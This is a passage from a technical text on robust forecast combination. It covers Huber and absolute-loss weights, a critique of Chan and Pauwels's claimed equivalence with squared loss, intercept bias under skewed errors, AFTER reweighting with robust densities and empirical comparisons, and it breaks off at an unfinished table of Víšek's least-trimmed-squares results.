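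In Python, statsmodels fits M-estimates with its RLM class. It now also has an MM-estimator, RLMDetSMM, which gives the same weights on every run because its starting values are not random. CVXPY handles the constrained Huber problem. EViews, which many economic forecasters use, offers M-, S- and MM-estimation from its menus. EViews' *Robust Least Squares* recommends M-estimation for outliers in the outcome, S-estimation for outliers in the regressors and MM-estimation for outliers in both.

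## What robust weights aim at when errors are skewed or heavy-tailed

In the examples so far, the bad period was an accident and the one right weight was about 0.60. When large errors are a regular part of how the forecasts behave, a robust loss and least squares may not estimate the same weights. Each method has a target, the weights that minimise the expected value of its loss, and its estimates approach that target as the record grows. If the two targets are the same, a robust loss is only a steadier way to estimate the least-squares weights; otherwise, the two methods will give different weights however long the record is.

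### When all losses share a target

Robust and squared-error losses have the same target weights if changing the weights changes only the spread of the combined error, not the shape of its distribution. The combined error is then m + σz, where m is its mean, σ is its standard deviation, and z has the same distribution whatever the weights. With a free intercept, a smaller σ lowers the expected value of any loss that grows with the size of the error, so minimizing any such loss gives the minimum-variance weights. Jointly normal errors have this property, as do errors from a multivariate Student t distribution, in which all the forecasters' errors share the same degrees of freedom.

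Different loss functions can still give different intercepts. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching*, uses a squared loss that penalizes positive and negative errors differently. Suppose a firm loses three times as much from a sales forecast that is too low as from one that is too high by the same amount. With normal errors, its best forecast lies 0.44 standard deviations above the mean, but the weights on the individual forecasts are the same as under least squares.

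Skewed errors break this separation. In *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*, Elliott and Timmermann (2004) derived the best weights for the most common alternatives to squared loss and showed that these weights can change significantly with the asymmetry of the loss and the skewness of the errors. Under squared loss, empirical studies have generally found that equal weights beat both estimated weights and the best individual forecast. They also showed that this ranking can reverse when the loss is asymmetric and the errors are skewed.

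Huber's loss and absolute loss are symmetric, so a forecaster might hope that they escape the problem.

### The claim that absolute and squared loss agree

Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, argue that they do, at least for weights that sum to one. They split each forecaster's error into a part common to all and a part uᵢ specific to forecaster i. With e for the combined error, the best weights under absolute loss satisfy

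E[uᵢ · sign(e)] = E[uⱼ · sign(e)] for every pair of forecasts i and j.

With two forecasts, this is E[x · sign(e)] = 0, where x is again the difference between the forecasts. It is the estimating equation from the section on loss functions, with ψ equal to the sign of the residual. Chan and Pauwels also set the common value to zero, which is wrong in general, but the comparison between forecasts does not require that value to be zero.

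They then claim that these weights also minimise mean squared error. For normal errors the proof takes one line, because the expected absolute error is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the same weights minimise both. Their Proposition 1 extends the claim to almost any distribution, requiring only that the errors are independent over time and have finite expected absolute values. In a 2019 version, *Equivalence of optimal forecast combinations under affine constraints*, they had presented the result as holding under a sufficient condition.

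Chan and Pauwels open with an example of two forecasters whose errors are skew-normal, a distribution that adds a skewness parameter to the normal. When the weights sum to one, absolute and squared loss both give forecast 1 a weight of 0.23. When the weights sum to one half, absolute loss gives it 0.16 and squared loss 0.11. Chan and Pauwels attribute the difference to the bias that arises when weights do not sum to one, because the two losses balance that bias against variance differently.

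The example is weaker evidence than it looks because its parameters, 0.4 and −0.3, give the errors skewness of only about 0.01 and −0.006. The errors are practically normal, so the two losses have to agree. The result for weights that sum to one half also does not follow from the problem as printed. The objective contains only the weighted sum of the two errors, so halving the sum of the weights halves the best weight under each loss, to about 0.115. The true error of such a combination also includes half the actual value, and with that term the losses can differ.

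The general proof has a gap. It starts from the average absolute error over T periods, squares it and multiplies by T, which leaves the best weights unchanged. The result equals

(1/T) Σ eₜ² + (1/T) Σ |eₜ||e_τ|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different periods. Chan and Pauwels argue that in a long record the slope of the second sum vanishes at the absolute-loss optimum, leaving only the slope of the mean squared error. But there are T(T − 1) pairs and only T squares. At the minimum the two slopes need only cancel, and a minute slope in the average pair is enough to offset a large one in the squares.

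### One normal forecaster and one heavy-tailed one

Two forecasters whose errors differ in shape are enough for a counterexample. Suppose forecast 2's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 in 90% of periods and 3 in the other 10%, as in the earlier contamination example, so their variance is 1.8. Forecast 1's errors are normal with the same variance and independent of forecast 2's. Both forecasts are unbiased, and the case meets every assumption of Proposition 1.

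Least squares aims at a weight of 0.50, since the variances are equal. Under absolute loss, the expected loss is proportional to

0.9 √(1.8a² + (1 − a)²) + 0.1 √(1.8a² + 9(1 − a)²),

which is smallest at a = 0.43. The table adds Huber's loss, with k = 1.345 and the MAD of the combined error as its scale, and a harsher case in which the wide errors have standard deviation 10 and forecast 1's variance rises to 10.9 to match. The last column gives the best weight if the wide errors never occurred.

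| Wide errors of forecast 2 | Squared | Huber | Absolute | Squared, without the wide errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The robust losses favour forecast 2 because it is more accurate in nine periods out of ten. Their weights lie between the least-squares target and the clean-data target. The absolute-loss weight raises the mean squared error by less than 2% in the mild case. In the harsh case, it raises the mean squared error by 42% but lowers the mean absolute error by 17%.

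A symmetric loss gives the right weights if the errors are symmetric and independent of the forecasts, as discussed in an earlier section. Here the errors are symmetric but not independent of the forecasts. When the two forecasts are far apart, forecast 2 is usually badly off, so the size of the combined error depends on x. The large combined errors are in effect forecast 2's errors carried over into the combination.

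Real forecasters also share much of their error, which brings the targets closer together. If a normal shock common to both forecasts makes up half of each error variance, the absolute-loss weight rises from 0.43 to 0.47 in the mild case and from 0.18 to 0.36 in the harsh case.

The choice between 0.50 and a lower weight depends on whether the wide errors will continue. If they were typing mistakes that have since stopped, the clean-data weight is better, and a robust loss moves the estimate towards it. If forecaster 2 will keep making them and large misses do serious harm, 0.50 is better.

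### Chan and Pauwels's simulations and survey test

Chan and Pauwels did not simulate a mixed case of this kind. They drew errors for five forecasters, first from skew-normal distributions and then from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. They used samples of 20 to 1,000 periods with 5,000 replications each, and two sets of true weights, one all positive and one ranging from −0.311 to 0.805. The average difference between the absolute-loss and squared-loss weights was close to zero at every sample size, and its spread narrowed as the samples grew.

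With the t errors, squared and absolute loss had to have the same target weights, because all five series came from one multivariate t distribution and every combination of them has the same shape. In small samples, the weights from the robust absolute loss varied less around that target than those from squared loss. The skew-normal test is harder to pass by construction, but only slightly, because the skewness of skew-normal errors can't exceed about 1.

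Their application uses one-year-ahead forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering 1999 to 2018. They kept the four forecasters who answered most regularly, which left 68 or 69 quarters. The errors for output growth had kurtosis between 6.9 and 11.3, against about 3 for inflation and unemployment. They estimated the weights on the first half of the record, added one quarter at a time, and scored the forecasts for the second half.

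| | Mean squared error, squared-loss weights | Mean squared error, absolute-loss weights | Mean absolute error, squared-loss weights | Mean absolute error, absolute-loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.705 |
| Output growth | 1.404 | 1.023 | 1.013 | 0.842 |
| Unemployment | 0.528 | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.679 |

For growth, the absolute-loss weights cut the mean squared error by 27%. Least squares is designed to minimize that error, so a different target cannot explain the gain, which must come from steadier estimates or from luck. For unemployment, the same weights raised the mean squared error by 28%. Chan and Pauwels attribute this to the absence of outliers, but that does not explain the whole increase. With three free weights, independent normal errors and 34 to 68 quarters, the lower precision of absolute loss should raise the mean squared error by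 roughly 2 to 5%. Errors of year-ahead forecasts overlap from quarter to quarter, which may account for some of the rest. With about 34 test quarters and one financial crisis in the data, neither result is much evidence about the next decade.

### Skewed errors and the intercept

Skewed errors distort the intercept first. Suppose a combination with the right weights has an error of −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. Its mean error is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so it needs no intercept, and its mean squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9.

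Now let Huber's loss choose an intercept m, with a threshold of 2 in raw units. (A MAD scale would collapse here, because 90% of the errors are identical.) The common errors leave a residual of −1 − m, within the threshold, and the rare ones pull with the maximum force of 2. The pulls balance when

0.9(−1 − m) + 0.1 × 2 = 0,

which gives m = −0.78. The combined forecast is now 0.78 too low on average, however long the record.

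| Loss | Intercept | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 9.00 | 1.80 |
| Huber, threshold 2 | −0.78 | 9.60 | 1.18 |
| Absolute | −1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Minimizing squared loss estimates the mean, minimizing absolute loss estimates the median, and minimizing Huber's loss estimates a value in between. The bias here is −1 + τ/9 for a threshold τ, so it shrinks as the threshold rises and disappears at τ = 9. At τ = 2, the bias is about −0.78, which adds about 0.6 to the mean squared error. Sun and colleagues let the threshold grow with the sample size to reduce this bias.

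If the skewed errors are independent of the forecasts, a robust fit with a free intercept finds the right combination weights, because the intercept absorbs the whole bias. Without an intercept, the bias can distort the weights. With two forecasts whose weights sum to one, the estimated weight on forecast 1 is off by −0.78 × E[x]/E[x²] in this example, where x is forecast 1 minus forecast 2. If x is 3 in half the periods and −1 in the others, forecast 1 is higher by 1 on average and its weight comes out 0.16 too low. Least squares doesn't have this bias, because it only needs x and the error to be uncorrelated. A forecaster who uses a robust loss on skewed errors should therefore include an intercept even when it should be zero in theory.

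An intercept cannot help if the skewness changes with x, for example if the +9 errors occur mostly when the forecasters disagree. The weights then shift as well.

Forecast errors for output growth are plausibly skewed in this way. Monostoriné Grolmusz cites Dovern and Janssen's study of 19 advanced economies from 1990 to 2013, which found that forecasters greatly overestimated growth in recessions, underestimated it slightly in recoveries, and were unbiased in expansions. Pooled over the business cycle, such errors have a long negative tail. A robust fit that gives recessions less weight therefore estimates something close to the forecast that suits an expansion.

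### Mean, median or most likely value

The median is the right aim when the loss from an error is proportional to its size. In the example, it lowers the average absolute error from 1.80 to 1.00. The mean is the right aim when large errors do disproportionately more harm, or when someone will add up the forecasts, because medians, unlike expected values, generally do not add up across years and departments. With these errors, a treasury that budgets with the median of each year's revenue would underestimate its expected total revenue over ten years by 10 units.

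Some users care only about how often a forecast beats a rival. In the example, a forecast at the median is exactly right nine times in ten and beats the mean forecast those nine times, although its mean squared error is higher. *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting* (Van Eijk, 2025) evaluates combinations of analysts' revenue forecasts with two such measures. The win rate is the share of forecasts closer to actual revenue than the analysts' simple average, and the hit rate is the share that correctly predict whether revenue will beat that average.

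Van Eijk's *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) estimates the mode, the most likely value, using error distributions that can be skewed. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the intercept is free. With asymmetric Laplace errors, which have exponential tails of different lengths on each side, the model beat a regression for the mean on both measures. Those are the right measures for an investor who bets on the direction of a surprise, but the result is not evidence that the forecasts have a smaller mean squared error.

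Individual forecasters may already be targeting something other than the mean. Monostoriné Grolmusz reports that Elliott and co-authors found a significant bias in close to 30% of individual US forecasts of output growth, and that economists in banking and industry apparently used more asymmetric losses than academics. Wang and colleagues note that the properties of optimal forecasts under squared loss do not generally hold under other loss functions. A forecast's bias can therefore be deliberate, and weights that sum to one do not remove it.

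### Estimating the intercept separately

A forecaster who wants the mean can keep the robust weights and replace the intercept:

1. Fit the weights by a robust loss, with an intercept in the regression.
2. Drop that intercept and compute the past errors of the weighted combination.
3. Add the ordinary average of those errors to later forecasts.

In the skewed example, step 3 gives an average close to 0 instead of −0.78. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) addresses the more general problem of removing the predictable part of a combined forecast's error after the weights are set, and notes that the correction works for any combination, optimal or not. A constant bias is the simplest kind of predictable error.

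The average is less precise than Huber's intercept. With errors of variance 9 and n independent periods, the average has variance 9/n, while Huber's intercept has variance of only about 0.55/n. But Huber's intercept also has a squared bias of 0.6 that doesn't shrink as n grows, so the average gives the lower mean squared error once the record exceeds about 14 periods. With 40 quarters, the average adds about 0.23 to the mean squared error, and Huber's intercept adds 0.62. Errors that persist from quarter to quarter make the average less precise and move the break-even point later.

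The correction also lets outliers influence the forecast again. In the eight-period record with the shock, the average error of the robust combination is 0.75, and the forecaster would add that amount to every later forecast because of one event. This makes sense only if similar events will recur, mostly in the same direction, and one shock in eight periods is too little evidence to tell. Outliers that are recording errors can be corrected first. For the rest, a compromise is to estimate the intercept with Huber's loss and a much higher threshold than the one used for the weights. In the skewed example, a threshold of 6 reduces the bias to −0.33, which adds 0.11 to the mean squared error, and still limits the influence of any one quarter.

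## Updating the weights each period with a robust loss

Robust regression estimates all the combination weights together from the whole record. The main alternative scores each forecaster's errors one period at a time and moves weight towards the forecasters with the best scores. The best-known rule of this kind is AFTER (aggregated forecast through exponential reweighting). Its theory comes from Yang (2000), *Combining forecasting procedures*, published in a journal in 2004.

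### The rule and one step by hand

AFTER starts from equal weights and needs an estimate sⱼ of forecaster j's typical error in earlier periods. It also needs an assumed error density h with a scale of 1. When the actual value arrives and forecaster j turns out to have missed by eⱼ, the weight changes to

new wⱼ = wⱼgⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ, where gⱼ = (1/sⱼ)·h(eⱼ/sⱼ).

The factor gⱼ is the density that forecaster j's past record implied for its next error, eⱼ. The loss is −ln h, so a normal density h gives squared loss, and gⱼ is then proportional to (1/sⱼ)·exp(−eⱼ²/(2sⱼ²)).

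Take the eight-period record without the shock, and suppose the two forecasters have equal weights before period 8. Over periods 1 to 7 their root mean squared errors were 0.645 and 0.903. In period 8 they missed by 0.7 and 1.3, so

g₁ = (1/0.645)·exp(−0.49/0.831) = 0.860 and g₂ = (1/0.903)·exp(−1.69/1.631) = 0.393.

The new weight on forecast 1 is 0.860/(0.860 + 0.393) = 0.69.

In the long run the exponential terms favour neither forecast, because each error is measured relative to that forecast's own typical error. The factor 1/sⱼ still favours forecast 1, multiplying its odds by about 0.903/0.645 = 1.40 every period. Starting from equal weights, forecast 1 has a weight of about 0.97 after ten periods and 0.999 after twenty.

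### Matching the best forecaster or improving on it

On this record, the squared errors sum to 0.20 with the least-squares weight of 0.60, 0.40 with the plain average, and 3.40 with forecast 1 alone, which AFTER is moving toward. AFTER does not use the correlation between errors, so it cannot find weights that exploit it.

In exchange, AFTER has far less to estimate. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, compare the unavoidable extra loss from trying to match the best forecaster with that from trying to find the best weights. With K forecasts and T periods, the first is of order (log K)/T, and the second is of order K·log(1 + T/K)/T when T exceeds K². For five forecasts and 40 quarters, these are 0.04 and 0.27. The constants are unknown, so the figures only suggest that the extra loss from trying to find the best weights is several times as large.

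The right aim depends on what the forecasters know. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2022), in *Combining forecasts for universally optimal performance*, simulate an outcome that is the sum of two equally important variables and noise. In one experiment, the first forecaster used one variable and the second used both, so the first had no information that the second lacked. AFTER clearly beat regression in this experiment when the variables strongly affected the outcome.

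In the other experiment, each forecaster used a different variable. If each variable has a coefficient of 2 and the variables and the noise all have variance 1, either forecaster alone has an error variance of 5, the plain average has 3, and giving each forecast a weight of one yields 1. AFTER performed poorly here because it could at best match one forecaster. Regression did well when the variables had strong effects, but did worse than the plain average when the effects were weak.

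### Robust losses in the rule

Wei and Yang (2012), in *Robust forecast combinations*, replaced the squared loss with absolute loss or Huber's loss. They reported that the robust versions beat the squared-loss version when outliers were likely and matched it when there were none. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, used a Student-t density.

The table shows the same step for period 8 under each loss, again starting from equal weights and using scales from periods 1 to 7. The scale is the mean absolute error for absolute loss, and the median absolute error divided by the median absolute value of a standard t variable for Student-t loss. The last column gives the number of ordinary periods forecast 1 would need to return to a weight of 0.50 after the shock, if the scales did not change.

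| Loss | Weight on forecast 1, no shock | Weight on forecast 1, with the shock | Periods to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.69 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 119 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Absolute | 0.67 | 0.004 | 15 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 6 |

With squared loss, one quarter in which both forecasters missed badly removes the better one from the combination for about thirty years. The robust losses shorten this period a great deal, but Huber's loss and absolute loss still give forecast 1 almost no weight.

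This happens because each forecaster has a separate scale. The shock added 6 to both errors, which is a larger multiple of forecast 1's usual error than of forecast 2's. A common shock therefore counts most heavily against the forecaster with the best record. Under absolute loss, each further unit of shock cuts the odds on forecast 1 by about 40%, however large the shock already is. In the regression, by contrast, doubling the shock left the Huber estimate unchanged.

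The Student-t density limits how much an outlier shifts the weights, because its loss grows so slowly that the two forecasts' penalties converge as the errors become very large. A shock of 60 would leave forecast 1 with a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.11 after a shock of 6.

Published methods also differ in when they estimate the scale, which affects the weights. Cheng and colleagues estimate it before the error arrives, as in the table. *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments* (Zhao, 2015) uses a rolling window that includes the newest error, so eⱼ²/(2sⱼ²) cannot exceed n/2 for a window of n periods. If the scales in the example include period 8, the weight on forecast 1 after the shock is 0.30 even with squared loss.

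The shock continues to affect the scales, however. Forecast 1's root mean squared error is now 2.44, against 1.86 for forecast 2, so forecast 1 keeps losing weight in ordinary periods. A scale based on the median avoids this, whichever loss the rule uses.

### Unknown tails

The Student-t version needs a value for ν. Estimating ν and the scale together by maximum likelihood can fail, because for small ν the likelihood can grow without limit as the scale shrinks to zero. Cheng and colleagues pick a few candidate values, such as 1 and 3, and run the rule for every pair of forecaster and ν. A forecaster's weight is the sum over the candidates, and over time the values of ν that suit the errors contribute most of it.

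Their mixed version adds the normal and double-exponential densities to the pool. In the shocked period, forecast 1's normal density falls by a factor of about e⁵⁴, while its Student-t density with three degrees of freedom falls by only about 640. After such a period, the Student-t terms determine the weights almost alone. In a record without outliers, the normal terms still influence the weights. The mixed version therefore suits records that are too short to show how heavy the tails are.

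### Why robust combining can produce more very large errors

A robust loss reduces the penalty for large errors, so a forecaster who is usually accurate but occasionally far off keeps a high weight. That forecaster's next large error then has a large effect on the combined forecast. Cheng and Yang (2015), in *Forecast combination with outlier protection*, found that robust combining can produce very large errors more often, even when it improves accuracy on average.

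In the earlier example of two forecasters with equal variances, when forecaster 2's occasional wide errors have a standard deviation of 10, squared loss favors neither forecaster in the long run. Absolute loss favors forecaster 2, whose mean absolute error is 1.52, compared with 2.63 for forecaster 1. But forecaster 2 misses by more than 10 in 3.2% of periods and forecaster 1 in only 0.25%, so AFTER with absolute loss ends up with about thirteen times as many errors of that size as forecaster 1.

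Cheng and Yang's remedy is a loss with three parts:

|e| + e²/m + m·B(e).

The function B is zero for ordinary errors and rises smoothly to one for errors beyond a limit. In the settings that Zhao takes from their paper, B starts to rise at 1.5m and reaches one at 2m. Because m is in the units of the errors, it needs a different value for each variable.

This loss increases the penalty for a very large error, whereas Huber's reduces it. It does not always reverse the ranking. With m = 5 in the example, the average loss is about 4.9 for forecaster 1 and 3.9 for forecaster 2, so forecaster 2 still leads, but by less. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors beyond 10 would have to put more weight on the third part.

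### What the risk bounds guarantee

A risk bound limits how much worse the combination can be than the best forecaster, which nobody knows in advance. Yang proves, for squared error, that the combination does as well as the best candidate up to a constant factor and an added penalty. Wei and Yang prove similar results for certain robust versions.

Cheng and colleagues bound the squared distance between the Student-t version's combined forecast and the conditional mean, which is the best forecast possible from the available information. Averaged over n periods and divided by the error variance, this distance is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: a multiple of the best forecaster's own distance, a penalty of log(J)/n for J forecasters with equal starting weights, and a term for errors in the estimated scales. Over 40 quarters, the penalty is 0.04 with five forecasters and 0.09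 with thirty.

The constant in front can be well above one, so the combination need not be close to the best forecaster in a short record. The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The errors follow the assumed density, or for the mixed version one of its three families, all of them symmetric around zero.
- The estimated scales always stay within a fixed factor of the true ones.
- The t distribution has more than two degrees of freedom, so that the variance exists.
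- No forecast ever strays more than a fixed number of scale units from the conditional mean.

The last condition allows outliers of any size in the outcome but excludes wild forecasts. Cheng and colleagues note that it also excludes some ordinary time-series models, such as a first-order autoregression, which predicts each value from the one before. If the condition fails, they can still bound the error in the estimated density, but not the squared error of the forecast.

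Online learning, which studies rules that update after every observation, requires weaker assumptions. Its guarantees limit regret, the amount by which a rule's total loss exceeds that of the best forecaster. *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2025) presents an exponential reweighting rule for squared loss that doesn't require knowing in advance how large a loss can be.

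Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, assume only that the second moment of the losses is at most some number θ. They point out that earlier guarantees contain a term, often the largest single loss, that can exceed all the others when tails are heavy. Their algorithms avoid this term and keep regret to the order of √(θT log K). Regret per period therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the record length. This is slower than AFTER's penalty shrinks, but the algorithms do not require assuming a density.

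The second moment of a squared-error loss is the fourth moment of the error, which is finite for a Student-t distribution only with more than four degrees of freedom. The inflation and growth errors that Harvey and Newbold measured have about five, just above this threshold. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) gives a method that adapts to tails of unknown heaviness. It explains that the usual learning rates, which set how fast the weights react, rely on bounded losses and do not carry over to heavy-tailed ones.

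### Simulations with the true model in the pool

Cheng and colleagues simulated autoregressions of order one to five and combined the forecasts of five fitted autoregressions, one of each order. Each series had 125 observations. Forecasting began after the 90th, and the score covered the last 20 periods. The table gives the squared distance from the conditional mean relative to AFTER with absolute loss, so values below one mean the forecasts were closer to the conditional mean than that method's. The normal and t errors have variance 1, and the log-normal errors have a shape parameter of 1, which makes them strongly skewed.

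| Method | Normal errors | Student-t errors, ν = 3 | Log-normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTER, squared loss | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| AFTER, Student-t | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AFTER, mixed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Least squares, non-negative weights that sum to one | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Plain average | 2.89 | 2.05 | 1.73 |
| Least squares, unrestricted | 7.96 | 95.28 | 174.00 |

With normal errors, the mixed version performs almost as well as squared loss, and with heavy tails it performs about 10% better. The constrained regression does nearly as well as the mixed version, although it uses squared loss. Unrestricted least squares performs very poorly because it estimates several free weights from at most 34 nearly identical forecasts, and heavy tails make its performance far worse.

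Two features of the design make AFTER look better. One of the five fitted models always has the correct order, and in that situation matching the best forecaster is the right aim. The score also leaves out the unpredictable part of the error, which makes the relative differences between methods look larger. If a good method's distance from the conditional mean adds 5% to the unavoidable variance, a method that scores twice as badly has a mean squared forecast error only about 5% higher. The comparison does not include a constrained regression with a robust loss, so it does not show how AFTER ranks against the M-estimates of the earlier sections.

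### The M3 competition

The M3 competition collected forecasts of 3,003 series from 24 methods. Cheng and colleagues used the 1,428 series with 18 forecast periods. They started combining after the sixth period and scored the combinations on the last nine. They left out regression because there were 24 forecasts and so few periods. The table gives the mean squared error relative to that of the plain average.

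| Method | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Worst series |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTER, squared loss | 0.697 | 0.639 | 13.3 |
| AFTER, absolute loss | 0.708 | 0.649 | 11.5 |
| AFTER, Student-t | 0.708 | 0.646 | 8.6 |
| AFTER, mixed | 0.696 | 0.645 | 7.7 |
| Inverse error variances | 0.784 | 0.838 | 5.2 |

AFTER beats the plain average by about 30%, but the choice of loss hardly matters on average. The robust densities help mainly in the worst cases, where the mixed version's largest loss is a little over half that of the squared-loss version.

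Part of the gain over the average comes from series with some absurd forecasts, which soon get almost no weight in AFTER but keep their full weight in the average. The design also helps AFTER, because every method made its 18 forecasts at once from the same starting point. A method that was too high in month six was therefore probably still too high in month seven. If forecasts were updated each month, errors would persist less, and past errors would be a weaker guide to future ones.

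Cheng and colleagues also selected 199 series that were likely to have heavy-tailed errors. They fitted a model with monthly effects and up to five lags to the data before the forecast period, and kept the series whose kurtosis exceeded 3. They probably meant excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, because only 14% of the series passed this threshold, whereas about a third of normal samples of this length would have a raw kurtosis above 3. On this subset, the ratio of the plain average's mean squared error to the mixed version's had a mean of 7.7 and a median of 2.3. They did not report AFTER with squared loss for these series, so the subset cannot show whether the gain came from the robust densities or from reweighting alone.

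### The US equity premium

In *Robust Forecast Combination for Elusive Return Predictability*, Yin and Procasky tested the robust versions on financial returns, which have heavy tails. They forecast the monthly return of the S&P 500 index over Treasury bills by combining fourteen regressions, each with one predictor such as the dividend yield or inflation, and estimated the weights over a ten-year rolling window. They scored each method by its out-of-sample R², the percentage by which its mean squared error is lower than that of a forecast that assumes a constant premium.

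| Period | Absolute | Huber | Squared | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2017 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.87 | 2.84 |
| 1957–1968 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 1969–1980 | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| 1981–1992 | 5.79 | 7.03 | 5.48 | 5.45 |
| 1993–2004 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2005–2017 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Yin and Procasky's conclusion that robust combinations consistently outperform the alternatives. Over the full period, absolute loss lowers the mean squared error by 0.27% compared with equal weights. The paper's significance tests compare each method with the constant-premium forecast, so they do not show whether the robust versions beat equal weights by more than chance.

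Absolute loss beat equal weights in four of the five subperiods. The full-period result for Huber's loss came from the years before 1993, especially 1981–1992, and it was the weakest of the four afterwards. It did best in recessions, with an R² of 7.21 against 4.57 for equal weights, but did worse than equal weights in expansions, with 1.44 against 2.15. Yin and Procasky also measured the forecasts' value to an investor as the gain in the certain annual return that the investor would find as good as the risky portfolio. The gain was 3.19 percentage points for absolute loss, 2.88 for equal weights and 2.28 for Huber's loss. Their version of Huber's loss treats positive and negative errors differently, so its results may not carry over to the symmetric loss.

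The small differences are unsurprising because the fourteen forecasts explain only a few percent of the variation in returns, so their errors are nearly the same and there is little basis for weighting them unequally. Large errors appear at the same end of the plots for almost all fourteen models, and Yin and Procasky interpret them as a sign that the models are unstable. These errors could equally come from market moves that no model foresaw, which would give little information about which forecaster to trust.

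### Many forecasters of similar skill

AFTER does worst when all forecasters are equally accurate. Zhao simulated 300 periods with 5 or 30 forecasters, whose errors were the sum of a shock common to all of them, with variance 1, and an individual error. When all 30 were equally accurate, the mean squared error of AFTER could reach 5 to 10 times that of the plain average, even though the errors contained no outliers.

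This is because chance differences in past errors lead AFTER to concentrate weight on one or a few forecasters, which loses most of the benefit of averaging. If the individual errors have variance v, the average of 30 forecasts has a mean squared error of 1 + v/30, and a single forecaster has 1 + v. At v = 20, the top of Zhao's range, these are 1.67 and 21, a ratio of 12.6.

How much accuracy is lost depends on how much error the forecasters share. In this design, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 1/(1 + v), which is only 0.05 at v = 20. If the correlation is 0.9, as is common among economic forecasters, even putting all the weight on one of 30 equally good forecasters raises the mean squared error by only 11% compared with equal weighting. The factor of 5 to 10 therefore applies to forecasters with largely independent errors and is not typical.

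In Zhao's outlier exercise, each forecaster had a 5% chance each period of an individual error between two and four standard deviations in size. Half the forecasters were good and half were poor. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the plain average, with a 24-period window.

| Who produces outliers | Forecasters | AFTER, squared | AFTER, outlier-protective | Inverse error variances |
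|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| Everyone | 30 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Good forecasters only | 5 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 0.95 |
| Good forecasters only | 30 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Poor forecasters only | 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Poor forecasters only | 30 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

The protective loss was better than the squared loss in every case, but by about 1% at most. The choice between AFTER and the plain average mattered much more. Weights proportional to the inverse of each forecaster's error variance beat both AFTER and the average, because they give good forecasters more weight while still using the rest. Zhao also simulated large shocks common to all forecasters. In those simulations AFTER was 3 to 23% worse than the plain average, and the two losses again gave nearly the same results. Zhao left out the absolute and Huber versions because their results were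 similar to those of the squared and protective ones.

### Limiting how far the weights concentrate

One way to keep the benefits of reweighting with fewer drawbacks is to add the plain average to the pool as another candidate, as Qian and colleagues do in their 2019 paper, so that AFTER can move towards it when it does best. In the eight-period record, the average had a root mean squared error of 0.21 over periods 1 to 7, against 0.645 for forecast 1, so its weight relative to forecast 1 would triple every period. A shock common to all the forecasts would then reduce the average's weight most, because its usual errors are the smallest, so anyone who adds it should use a Student-t or mixed density.

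Zhao suggests resetting the weights to equal values at regular intervals, because AFTER otherwise carries old errors forward for a long time after forecasters' accuracy has changed. Zhao also suggests sorting the forecasters into a few groups by past accuracy, averaging within each group and applying AFTER to the group averages.

Zhao tried both on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with five groups, a window of 20 quarters and a reset every five years. The data covered 1968 to 1990 and 2000 onward, with consumer price inflation available only for the later period. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the robust loss beat the plain average in all seven combinations of variable and period. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.58 times the average's (for consumer prices) to 0.98 times (for output growth after 2000). At two to four quarters ahead, it beat the average in only 8 of 21 cases.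 Squared loss did about as well as the robust loss, with a lower error in three of the seven one-quarter cases.

Grouping made a clearer difference than the choice of loss. Without grouping, the mean squared error of the combined forecasts was 9.1% higher on average. Zhao chose the window and the rule for including forecasters partly because they worked well on these data, so the gains on new data are likely to be somewhat smaller.

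## Robust weights compared with least squares, equal weights and medians

Several groups have tested AFTER with robust losses, but few have tested robust regression. Hallman and Kamstra (1989), in *Combining algorithms based on robust estimation techniques and co‐integrating restrictions*, made an early case for it and proposed a statistic for comparing combinations out of sample. They expected their procedures to do no worse than other approaches, and to do better when the data are contaminated or the series are integrated, meaning they wander without returning to a fixed level.

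### Least trimmed squares on British growth

Víšek used least trimmed squares (LTS) to combine five forecasts of British economic growth, from the Henley Centre, the London Business School, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, the OECD and the firm Phillips and Drew. The data run from the first quarter of 1977 to the second quarter of 1985. For each of the last 13 quarters, Víšek estimated the weights from the preceding quarters and then forecast growth. The table gives the sum of squared forecast errors over those 13 quarters.

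| Form of the regression | Least squares | LTS |
|---|---|---|
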